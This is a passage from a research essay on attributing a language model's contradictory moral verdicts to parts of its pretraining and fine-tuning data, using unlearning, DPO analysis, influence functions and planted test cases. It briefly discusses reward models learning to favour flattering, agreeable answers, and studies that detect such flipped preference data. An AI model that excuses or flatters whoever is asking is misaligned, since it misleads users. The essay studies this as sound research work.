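| Unlearning | 7 billion parameters, a few hundred documents | 200 | $600 |

Of these methods, only retraining from scratch produces a model that was never trained on the removed text. The effect of the removal is also fairly durable. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained without text on biological weapons risks. After fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, they improved but still did noticeably worse on a test of it than they would have without the filtering. However, retraining from scratch is affordable only for small models, which may not have stable moral verdicts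 in the first place.

Continued training starts from a saved checkpoint of a larger model. Nadkarni and colleagues used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They looked for facts that a model got wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next, changed the training text between those checkpoints, and repeated that stretch of training. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact lowered accuracy on these facts, but it stayed at least 30 percentage points above what guessing the most common answer would give. Replacing every document that mentioned either half eliminated the learning, but required changing 17% to 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Results differed even when they reran the same stretch with no changes, which they attribute to splitting the work across many processors, so they repeated each run three to five times.

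To use this design on a verdict pair, the researcher would run both prompts on every saved checkpoint of Olmo 3 and look for the stretch of training in which the two answers separate. If the answer to the request for advice changes to "permissible" over a few billion tokens, withholding forum threads from that stretch is a good test. If the answers separate slowly over trillions of tokens, no short stretch will contain the cause, and a null result would mean little. Either way, the model has already been trained on much scripture and forum text before the checkpoint. Continued training can therefore show that a strand moves the verdict at that stage, but not what a model would be like without the strand. The design suits the rewriting conditions better than the removal conditions, since rewritten threads can override the effects of earlier training.

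Unlearning takes the least compute of these tests but gives the weakest evidence. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the team that ran the unlearning experiments on Olmo 3, argues that unlearning can only screen candidates for a proper test. Suppressed behaviour can return when a model trains on unrelated facts, and the procedure can damage related knowledge. A model that stops giving its verdict on white lies after unlearning sermons may have lost the source of that verdict, or only some of the vocabulary it needs to express one.

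The same paper argues that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the corpus are different experiments, and that an estimate for one doesn't apply to another. Its example is a study that traced toxic language in a small model to its training text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of the corpus reduced it by 33%, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores for whole documents had mixed the toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Penalising the model during training for learning from particular clusters of tokens reduced toxicity four- to tenfold.

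A moral study could run into the same problem, since a forum thread about a white lie is mostly story and only partly judgment. Scoring the comments separately from the story would help. Researchers can then use unlearning, which takes little compute, to find the strands worth a closer look, and test those with continued training in a model large enough to have stable verdicts. The from-scratch runs with a small model should come last, after researchers have written down the shift they predict for each strand.

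## Separating the effect of later training from that of the pretraining corpus

Suppose a base model condemned the lie about the wedding speech on both prompts. Its developer then fine-tuned it on thousands of replies that comfort people who tell stories about themselves, and on hardly any general questions about lying. The finished assistant might excuse the lie in the request for advice and still condemn it in the bare question. This contradiction would be stable enough to pass every test for a verdict pair, but it would come from fine-tuning rather than from a disagreement between sermons and forums in the pretraining corpus. Scoring that corpus would still give each verdict an influence profile, and the two profiles would probably differ, if only because the prompts differ in style.

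### Asking the base model first

The simplest safeguard is to run both prompts on the base model and on every later version the developer has released. The table shows three possible results. Each cell gives invented log-odds of "wrong" for the bare question, then for the request for advice.

| Version of the model | Contradiction inherited | Contradiction created | Contradiction enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
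| Base model | 1.4, −1.3 | 1.3, 1.2 | 0.4, −0.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.3, −2.4 | 1.9, −0.8 | 1.5, −1.2 |
| Final model | 2.6, −2.7 | 2.4, −2.5 | 2.6, −2.4 |

If the base model already had the contradiction, the researcher can trace it there and ignore later training. If fine-tuning created it, the pretraining corpus can explain at most the verdict "wrong", and the researcher should look for the source of the other verdict first in the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning enlarged it, the researcher needs to search both the pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning data, because the base model leaned in opposite directions but too weakly to pass even the relaxed threshold of 1.1.

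Base models are hard to question in this way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave survey questions to three of them, and each chose the first option listed at least 94.9% of the time. They concluded that these answers did not express preferences. If the options are "wrong or permissible", a model with this bias would seem to condemn everything. Averaging the log-odds over both orders of the options should remove most of the bias. Taking the difference between the two prompts also helps, because a bias that shifts both by the same amount cancels out.

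### What pretraining supplies

There is good evidence that base models already distinguish kinds of moral concern. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they found the direction in the model's activations that separated roughly 200 short scenarios involving that foundation from other scenarios. They then measured how far Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation lay along the direction, compared with a baseline for mere social conventions.

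The posts were separable from the baseline in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Tuning changed this separation differently in different model families, raising it by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and lowering it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that later training selectively rewires a moral structure already built in pretraining. Some of the declines may be an artefact of comparing each pair of models at the layer where the base model scored highest, since a layer chosen for its high score in one model will tend to score lower in any other.

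The main limitation for a verdict pair is that recognising a moral concern is different from reaching a verdict. A base model could reliably distinguish care from authority and still give no consistent verdict on white lies.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied models' behaviour using a design they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets that developers had used to tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They tuned each base model on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination. Models tuned on the same dataset should behave alike if the behaviour comes from the instruction data, while models with the same base should behave alike if it comes from pretraining.

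Itzhak and colleagues tested models for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its survival rate of 90% is presented as a mortality rate of 10%. They then measured how well the models' bias scores grouped by base model and by fine-tuning dataset. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for base models, 0.028 for datasets and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining therefore had more effect than fine-tuning, although neither grouping was tight. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

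OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the first result can't be attributed to their corpora alone. For most of the experiment the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and may limit how much tuning can change a model. The experiment also measured a framing effect, which is different from a moral verdict. Still, the design would suit the wedding speech well. A researcher could take one open-data base model that contradicts itself and another that doesn't, tune each on both instruction datasets, and see whether the contradiction depends on the base model or the dataset.

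### When stances change

Explicit opinions seem easier to change than cognitive biases. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and had nearly peaked after 9% of the training steps. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, its share of neutral answers rose by only 1 point and its share of supportive answers rose by 15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat had this effect because its replies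 were generated by GPT-3.5 and tended not to take sides.

Preference optimization then changed the model's stances less. On abortion, immigration and climate change, the most common method moved no stance by more than 13 points, but two other methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. The researchers attribute the generally small effects to the data, since the better and worse answers in a standard preference dataset usually take the same stance. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite stances, preference optimization could reshape the model's values.

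These results are compatible with those on cognitive biases if tuning mainly changes the behavior its examples address. Few instruction examples would teach a framing effect, whereas WildChat contains many opinionated discussions. (Ceron and colleagues found high correlations for political stances in both pretraining and post-training data, which fits either account.) If tuning does work this way, we need to know how often the post-training data discusses kind lies to explain the wedding speech case, and that data is small enough to search in full.

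### Eleven mixtures of two opinions

None of this shows what happens when the training data itself contains disagreement. Liu and colleagues tested that directly by controlling the disagreement. They used questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and Evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

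The religious comparison had 104 questions. The researchers set half aside and wrote 25 rewordings of each of the other 52, giving 1,300 training examples. They made eleven versions of this corpus, raising the share of answers that matched the Evangelical majority from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining answers matched the majority of the rest of the population.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were each trained on every mixture along five paths. One path was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. The others added direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO has the model write several answers to a question, here eight, and reinforces those that earn more reward than the set's average. The training data was evenly balanced until the last step of each path, which introduced an imbalance.

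The score was the share of answers that agreed with the first group, leaving out answers that matched neither group. If a corpus with 60% Evangelical answers produces a model that gives the Evangelical answer on 80% of questions, the model has amplified the imbalance by 20 points. The table gives the amplification for religion, averaged over the three models and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor one-sided. The highest possible average is 25 points.

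| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions left out |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.8 | −3.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.8 | −4.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.6 | −2.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 6.3 | −5.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 15.8 | −6.2 |

On questions that the training covered, every path pushed the models further towards the majority than the corpus leaned. On the questions left out, the models still moved towards the majority, but by less than the corpus leaned.

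Part of the amplification comes from counting only each model's most probable answer. If "wrong" is the answer in 60% of the examples for a question, a model that learns this proportion exactly will always have "wrong" as its most probable answer. With the examples scattered at random over 25 rewordings, an opinion with a 60% share overall would be the majority opinion on about 85% of the questions. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the amplification shrank, most under SFT, but did not disappear.

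The models amplified much less when they reasoned before answering. For this version, GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for each answer in the fine-tuning data, and the models learned to write such arguments themselves. A model fine-tuned on 60% Evangelical answers then sided with Evangelicals on roughly 60% of the questions. The models still acquired the corpus's opinions, but in proportions closer to the original. A verdict pair may therefore change when reasoning is switched on, so the researcher should record which setting produced it.

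### Why DPO keeps earlier preferences

DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ the probability that a frozen copy from the start of DPO gives it. The loss on a pair is

−log σ( β [ log (π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log (π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant, 0.1 in this experiment. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer more than its frozen copy does.

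With the two answers "wrong" and "permissible", the expression in square brackets is simply the change in the log-odds. If f₀ is the starting log-odds of "wrong", f the log-odds after training, and q the share of pairs in which "wrong" is the chosen answer, the average loss is lowest at

f = f₀ + (1/β) log( q / (1 − q) )

The corresponding result for supervised fine-tuning is f = log(q / (1 − q)), which doesn't depend on the starting point. For a model that begins with log-odds of 3, a balanced set of examples would bring the log-odds down to 0 under supervised fine-tuning and leave them at 3 under DPO. The DPO formula also shows why DPO can amplify a majority in the data so strongly. With β at 0.1, a 60% majority moves the log-odds by 4. Real training stops before reaching the minimum of the loss, so actual shifts are smaller.

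The experiments fit this calculation. Liu and colleagues gave eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B political leanings of different strengths and then trained them further. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced corpus made every copy neutral. DPO on a balanced corpus changed each copy's leaning only slightly, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

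Adding GRPO after DPO made early preferences even more persistent. Four of the eleven Llama copies, five copies of Qwen3-8B and eight of OLMo-2-7B never became neutral, whatever the final mixture. One likely reason is that DPO makes a model so confident that all eight of its answers agree. The answers then earn nearly the same reward, which leaves GRPO little to reinforce.

Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, so this order of training is the most relevant here. By analogy, if the model's contradiction is present after supervised fine-tuning, the two later steps will probably preserve it. A contradiction in the base model might not survive, because supervised fine-tuning was the step that most easily erased earlier preferences.

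In another experiment, the researchers halved the change that the last training step had made to the parameters. Among models trained in two steps, 48% to 59% of the answers switched sides if the last step had reversed an earlier political preference, compared with at most 1% if both steps had favoured the same party. Halving the difference between Olmo 3's base and final models in the same way could be a quick test of where a verdict comes from. If the verdict on the request for advice goes back to "wrong", the leniency probably came from later training.

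### A divided corpus and a consistent model

A corpus can therefore contain conflicting moral verdicts and still produce a model that gives consistent ones. If 70% of the relevant text condemns kind lies and 30% excuses them, the model may condemn them every time. Counting the verdicts in each strand of the training data would reveal both opinions, but that is no evidence that the model will express both.

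A sharp contradiction in a finished assistant may also come from strands of the pretraining corpus that hardly differ. Suppose that 55% of the text resembling the bare question condemns the lie, and 55% of the text resembling the request for advice excuses it. If a base model reproduced these proportions, its log-odds of condemning the lie would be only about 0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. Later training that amplified both could turn them into firm and opposite verdicts.

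Which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether the model can distinguish the two kinds of text. In the survey experiment it couldn't, because both groups' answers followed the same questions in the same format. Sermons and forum threads look very different, so a model trained on both can learn a separate majority view for each. Post-training removes much of this difference by formatting everything as a chat, which could make a contradictory base model more consistent.

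### Carrying influence through fine-tuning

If the contradictory verdicts appear only in a tuned model, the researcher may still want to know which pretraining documents contributed. An ordinary influence function treats training as a single stage. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to two stages, pretraining and tuning.

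Extra weight on a pretraining document z shifts the pretrained parameters by H⁻¹g(z), as before. To work out how this shift affects the tuned model, Bao and colleagues assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters:

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

Here θ_pt is the list of pretrained parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating shows that a small shift in θ_pt moves the tuned parameters by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ times that shift, where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Leaving out the constant α, which doesn't affect the ranking of documents, the score is

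I(z) = ∇f(θ_ft) · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g(z)

where θ_ft is the tuned model's parameters and H_pt the pretraining Hessian.

The new factor determines how much of a document's effect survives fine-tuning. Along a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the surviving fraction is α / (h + α). If the fine-tuning data doesn't constrain a direction, h is 0 and the whole effect survives. If h is nine times α, a tenth survives. In the example that opened this section, the comforting replies would strongly constrain the directions that affect the model's response to the request for advice, so most of the sermons' influence on that verdict would disappear.

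Developers don't usually include such a penalty, so the method depends on tuned models staying near their base models anyway. In the two pairs the researchers checked, the parameters had moved by at most 8% of their overall size. That makes the assumption plausible for light fine-tuning, though it doesn't show that the penalty describes what kept the models close. The formula also covers only one stage of later training. Olmo 3 has several, and during reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, which change as training proceeds.

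The main test used BLOOMZ-560m, a small tuned model, and factual questions such as where a person was born. Sentences stating the fact ranked higher under the two-stage scores than under single-stage scores, gradient similarity or BM25, but all the methods were far from perfect. The advantage nearly vanished with a larger damping term, so the size of that term needs to be chosen in advance.

Dolly-v2-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model, generated the claim that fortune cookies came from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score was on the right subject but made the opposite claim, stating that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that a similar cookie existed in Kyoto in the 19th century. An essay condemning white lies could likewise be the top source for a verdict that excuses them, which is another reason to measure influence on the log-odds and to label each document's verdict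 separately.

### Influence on human feedback

Later training may also draw on people's judgments of the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. If they preferred answers that reassure the user, the assistant could learn to excuse whoever is asking.

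Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores can find preference comparisons that favour flattering or overly agreeable answers. They took 15,000 comparisons and reversed about 4% of them to favour such answers. They then trained a reward model on the altered set and scored each comparison by its effect on the model's errors on 171 carefully chosen pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective.

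A reversed comparison ranked above an untouched one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a similar test with comparisons reversed to favour long answers, it did so 80% of the time. Other scoring methods, based on distance or the reward model's uncertainty, reached about 60%. Min and colleagues also applied the length test to the original, unreversed data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

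The method needs a test set aimed at the suspected bias, but 50 pairs can be enough. The pairs should resemble the training data, because the figure for length fell from 80% to 62% with pairs from a different dataset. For the wedding speech, the researcher could write pairs of replies to requests for advice, with one reply excusing a kind lie and the other condemning it in an equally friendly tone. The researcher could then look for the comparisons that most raised the reward for excusing the lie.

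These scores apply only to the reward model. Estimating how much the language model's verdict changed when it trained on the rewards would need a separate experiment. DPO uses no reward model, so the researcher would have to score the preference pairs for their effect on the language model itself.

### Text that other models wrote

Even perfect attribution scores for the post-training data might trace a verdict only to text that another model wrote. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a program that reads papers, code and documentation to find out which models and datasets contributed to a release. It found 1,060 such dependencies across four well-documented releases, in chains up to eight steps long. Hundreds of models and datasets contributed to Olmo 3 alone.

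One of them is Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It generated answers for Olmo 3's DPO data and judged answers during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Adhikesaven and colleagues class the Qwen models as only partially open, and without those models' training data, a verdict can't be traced back any further. Suppose the training example that did most to make Olmo 3 excuse the wedding lie was a reply from Qwen. Qwen may have learned its leniency from advice forums, novels or Alibaba's instructions, and nobody outside the company could check which.

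Qwen's judging is even harder to trace because it adds none of Qwen's text to the training data. Olmo 3 trains on its own answers, and Qwen's judgments affect only which of them earn a reward. An attribution method would score those answers without detecting Qwen's influence on the rewards.

This also affects the removal experiments. A sermon on the web could have influenced Olmo 3 directly, through its pretraining corpus, and indirectly, through another model that was trained on the sermon and later used to generate training examples for Olmo 3. Deleting scripture from the pretraining corpus removes only the direct influence. If the retrained model still condemns the lie after the usual post-training, scripture may have influenced it through the generated examples.

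Deleting the model-written examples that discuss morals isn't enough, because the remaining examples can also pass on the leanings of the model that wrote them. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of language, knowledge and mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings in every combination tested, including when they were trained on answers to the mathematics problems. The effect was strongest for religious opinions, and it also appeared when teacher and student came from different model families.

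ModSleuth finds only dependencies that developers have disclosed, so the true number is probably higher. When dividing the data, a researcher can give model-written text its own label instead of assigning it to a strand by its style. The researcher can also put the verdict pair to Qwen3 32B. If its verdicts contradict each other in the same way as Olmo 3's, copying becomes a serious possibility. The researcher could then repeat Olmo 3's post-training with answers and judgments from a different open-data model, whose corpus can be searched.

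## What a clean or a failed mapping would show

A researcher who has scored the corpus, removed the strands and questioned the base model will see one of five results, or a mixture of them.

| Result | Explanation that gains | Explanation that loses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct profiles, and removal confirms them | Rival strands produced the two verdicts | The same text produced both, and only the wording differs |
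| Distinct profiles, but removal doesn't confirm them | The scores picked up style, or other text teaches the same verdicts | Each verdict depends on its own strand |
| One shared profile for both verdicts | The model draws on the same text and responds to the situation or the wording | Rival strands produced the two verdicts |
| Influence scattered over the whole corpus | The verdicts have no particular source, or the method is too weak to find it | A few kinds of text dominate |
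| Contradiction absent from the base model | Later training produced it | Pretraining on rival strands was enough to produce it |

**Removal confirms distinct profiles.** In this outcome, a double dissociation, removing each strand of training data weakens only its own verdict. If the same documents produced both verdicts, removing either strand should affect both. The result also counts against the suggestion that the subject itself leads any careful reader to both verdicts, because a model could then lose either strand and still reach them. It doesn't show whether the forums influence the model through their conclusions or their style. Only rewriting the verdicts in the forum text can settle that.

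If removing the suspected sources from the training data doesn't weaken the verdicts as predicted, the scores may have responded to the forum-like wording of the request for advice, or some other text may teach the same verdicts. If the "wrong" verdict weakens only when the researcher removes both scripture and Kantian philosophy, the conjecture keeps some support, but the source is broader than the one first named. If no removal weakens it, the profiles were probably an artefact.

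**If both verdicts share a profile,** the result favours van Nuenen and Sachdeva's view that the narrator's perspective acts as a cue. Research on models' activations makes this view plausible. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for the directions that correspond to six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. The directions were related but did not merge into a single moral detector, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that models represent the tension between concerns rather than a judgment already made. Such a model could use the same texts for both prompts, with the situation determining which concern prevails. This evidence is only suggestive, since two traditions could also have shaped the same direction.

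Context changes a model's moral verdicts, but usually by too little to explain a contradictory pair. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), adding context to a scenario typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose breaking a rule, and consequentialist context had the largest average effect. In a verdict pair, the probability of "wrong" falls from at least 90% to at most 10%. That drop of at least 80 points is much larger than the average effect, but the researcher picked the pair for being extreme, so context may have had an unusually large effect on it.

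The researcher should split each strand by verdict before accepting a shared profile. If Kantian essays score 0.8 and consequentialist essays score −0.8 on one prompt, and 0.1 and −0.1 on the other, the philosophy strand averages zero on both, which hides the difference between the prompts.

**Scattered influence** would be the least informative result, because the scores would look the same whether the verdict had no particular source or noise hid a real signal.

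If the base model doesn't contradict itself, the researcher should look at both the later training data and the rewards. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model on dilemmas from classical literature, including nineteenth-century novels, and it began to argue in a more prescriptive tone. A version trained on synthetic dilemmas acquired most of the same tone, so the researchers attribute it to the automated judge that rewarded the arguments.

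### How far each result should move an opinion

Suppose the whole test, including removal, gives a clean result for 30% of the contradictions that rival strands produced and for 5% of those with some other cause. A clean result would then multiply the odds that the conjecture is true of this verdict pair by 6 (0.30 / 0.05). A failure has a probability of 0.70 if the conjecture is true and 0.95 if it is false, so it would multiply those odds by about 0.74.

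Someone who gives the conjecture even odds should move to 86% after a clean result and 42% after a failure. Failure is weaker evidence because a test that misses 70% of true cases will usually fail whether or not the conjecture is true. It would take about six independent failures to cancel one clean result. Failures on six verdict pairs from one model wouldn't be independent, since a bad classifier or a poor approximation to the Hessian could cause all six.

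The test's power determines how much to read into a failure, while style controls mostly determine how much to trust a clean result. If the test found 80% of true mappings, a failure would lower the probability that the mapping is true from 50% to 17%. If the detection rate instead stayed as assumed and style effects raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, a clean result would raise that probability from 50% to only 67%.

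Treating all failures alike also loses information, so the table divides them, using more invented rates. It leaves out contradictions absent from the base model, because the researcher would not trace those to the pretraining corpus alone.

| Result | Probability if true | Probability if false | Odds multiplied by | From 50% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mapping | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% | 60% |
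| Any failure | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% | 16% |
| – One shared profile | 5% | 35% | 0.14 | 13% | 3% |
| – Scattered or unconfirmed | 65% | 60% | 1.08 | 52% | 21% |

On these figures, a clear shared profile is strong evidence against the conjecture, while scattered or unconfirmed influence is hardly evidence. If a paper reported only "no clean mapping found", readers could not tell which of these results the paper had found.

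### Planting a contradiction

The researcher can replace the assumed rates with measured ones by giving a model a contradiction whose sources are known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with facts. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about invented functions and invented rules for sorting objects into queues. No other text could have taught the model these things, so an accurate attribution method should rank those documents first. The researchers measured recall, the share of a fact's N source documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked.

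As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a gradient-based method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Decoys that copied the format of the test questions but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero and lowered EK-FAC's further. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. A moral verdict probably has thousands of sources and even more decoys, so influence might appear scattered even if the conjecture were true. Strand averages may be more reliable than rankings of single documents, but this needs to be tested.

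Part of the trouble comes from how the methods process a training document. As with the model's answer, the gradient of a word's log-probability shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the word. A word that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of the log-odds gradient. In a sermon, that might be "sin" at the end of "a lie is a sin", which is the word that matters here. Using log-odds for the model's answer doesn't fix this, because the lost signal is in the document. When Yu, Wang and colleagues used log-odds for each word of the training documents and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. On a separate set of facts, retraining without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 46% when the ranking used both changes, and by 30% when it used neither.

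A moral study should adopt these changes with care. Because the model was trained on the ordinary loss, a score based on log-odds no longer estimates the effect of giving a document extra weight. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens also discards those that push towards "permissible". The researcher should keep the largest scores in both directions, and use the unmodified scores to estimate a strand's total effect.

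In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built harder decoys. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and on altered copies that kept the topic, names and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. The best of eleven text-matching methods put a true source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranker trained on known sources did so 52.2% of the time. The study didn't test influence functions. For moral verdicts, an equivalent decoy would be a forum thread that tells the same story as a source but contains no moral judgment.

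To plant a moral contradiction, a researcher needs an act that no one has morally judged in a real text. For example, "corling" a letter could mean folding it a third time before handing it over. The researcher could write sermons that condemn corling and forum threads that excuse it, then continue pretraining an open-data model on both. If the model then answers "wrong" to a bare question and "permissible" to a request for advice, the researcher already knows that a correct mapping would trace the first verdict to the sermons and the second to the threads.

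Each body of text should follow its own rule. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), which studies models trained on contradictory answers, suggests that a model absorbs errors more easily when it can predict them from the problem, so "a *coherent* false system would go unfiltered". If sermons condemned corling at random, the model might have no firm verdict to trace.

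Measuring false alarms requires a second set of invented acts, for which the contradictory verdicts don't come from rival strands of the training data. Forum users condemn these acts in general discussion but excuse them when someone confesses, so the model learns both verdicts from the forum threads. The sermons mention the acts without judging them, so any result that traces the verdict "wrong" to the sermons is a false alarm.

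One training run can include many invented acts. Suppose the test finds 12 of 40 true mappings and reports 2 false ones in 40, matching the assumed rates of 30% and 5%. The true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be from 1% to 17%, so a clean result might multiply the odds by less than 2 or by more than 20. With 200 acts of each kind and the same 5% rate, the range narrows to about 3% to 9%. Even then, the result will probably overstate the test's power on real text, because the planted text is tidy and comes at the end of training, while real sermons and threads are messy and spread over trillions of tokens.

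### From separate sources to lost contexts

A confirmed mapping would show that two opposed verdicts have separate sources. MacIntyre's thesis also requires that the moral rules have lost the context that gave them their point, and that there is no common standard for comparing their premises, but influence scores don't measure either condition.

Suppose a model is trained only on the rulings of an observant religious community and the papers of a school of consequentialists, and reports both faithfully. Members of both groups know what their rules are for and still argue about how to apply and improve them. The model would condemn the lie about the wedding speech in one style and excuse it in the other. Its profiles would differ, and removing either body of text would weaken only the matching verdict. The mapping would be just as clean as if the model had learned from fragments.

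MacIntyre's later work gives reason to expect this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) follows three Western traditions of enquiry and then treats liberalism as a fourth, which began by rejecting tradition and became one. Each has its own standards of justice and rationality. *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre* raises a related objection, that two developed societies with rival traditions can reach "diametrically opposed verdicts" with no neutral way to choose between them. It replies in part, on MacIntyre's behalf, that people within a tradition at least have shared standards to appeal to. Opposed verdicts and opposed influence profiles are therefore both compatible with healthy traditions.

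Influence scores don't measure whether moral language, such as the language of rights, still has the context that once made sense of it. In the introduction to the essay collection *MacIntyre's After Virtue at 40*, Angier summarises Stephen Mulhall's explanation of why MacIntyre dismisses the language of rights so briskly, which is that people have cut it off from the narrative that made it intelligible. A legal blog that appeals to a right to the truth would get the same influence score whether or not Mulhall and MacIntyre are correct.

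The scores could mislead readers into thinking that the moral considerations in the texts can be measured on a common scale. Sermons and forum threads are both scored by their effect on the log-odds of "wrong", so one can be said to have twice the effect of the other. But this measures how much each text influences the model's verdict, not how much God's command matters compared with a friend's comfort.

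### Evidence that could bear on the rest of the thesis

A clean mapping would tell researchers which texts to examine for lost context. Readers who haven't seen the influence scores could take the most influential documents in each strand, along with older sermons and essays, and record whether each explains what its rule is for. If the older texts often explained the purpose of truthfulness and the modern ones that influence the verdict rarely did, that would fit MacIntyre's account. It wouldn't be conclusive, since a preacher may leave out the purpose of a rule because everyone in the church knows it.

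Retraining offers a more direct test of the model. The researcher removes the reasons from the scripture strand but keeps the condemnations, then compares the retrained model with one that lost an equal amount of other religious text. If both give the verdict "wrong" equally strongly, the model didn't need the reasons to learn the rule. It might then resemble MacIntyre's Polynesians, who kept the taboo without being able to explain it. This finding would apply only to the model, since a language model could learn a bare list of prohibitions even from texts whose writers understood the reasons for them.

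Philosophers have also proposed a test for common measure. Jeffrey Stout's *Ethics After Babel* (1988) argues against MacIntyre that people can recognise a disagreement only if they already share many beliefs, so no moral dispute is hopeless in principle. Quirk, in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, accepts that disagreement requires shared beliefs but thinks these may be too general to help settle it. Two people can agree that slavery is wrong and still disagree about what counts as slavery. To settle a dispute, they need either "middle-level" principles, specific enough to guide a kind of case, or a shared skill in applying general ones. Quirk concludes that they are speaking different moral languages only when both are missing. He says it is an empirical question whether liberal societies have enough agreement.

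A middle-level principle for the wedding speech might be that a kind lie is worse if the listener will rely on it. The researcher could collect such principles from the influential documents and ask committed readers from each tradition which ones they accept and how they would apply them to new cases. If the preacher and the forum users agree on most of the principles, the two verdicts come from separate sources but have a common measure, and the part of MacIntyre's thesis that denies such a measure fails here. If they agree only that honesty and kindness are good, the case comes closer to meeting Quirk's condition for a real impasse.

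Stout's side may also find common ground in the acceptance of a plurality of moral principles, which The New York Review of Books notes is itself a common ethos in modern liberal societies. Judges, forum users and many preachers may share it. Quirk would presumably answer that agreeing to tolerate disagreement doesn't tell anyone what to say about the speech.

Texts can supply only part of this evidence. Quirk draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who holds that understanding another culture means coming to share its practical skills, which nobody can fully write down as beliefs. If he is right, a corpus might contain no common measure even though the people who wrote it could find one by living and working together.

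### Did the labels create the separation?

One objection is that the strands aren't really separate, because they share origins. According to Church Life Journal, Elizabeth Anscombe's 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" treats law and obligation as concepts left over from belief in a divine lawgiver. On that view, the Kantian essay, the criminal statute and the sermon come from the same source, and a neat map of four traditions shows one large tradition and its critics.

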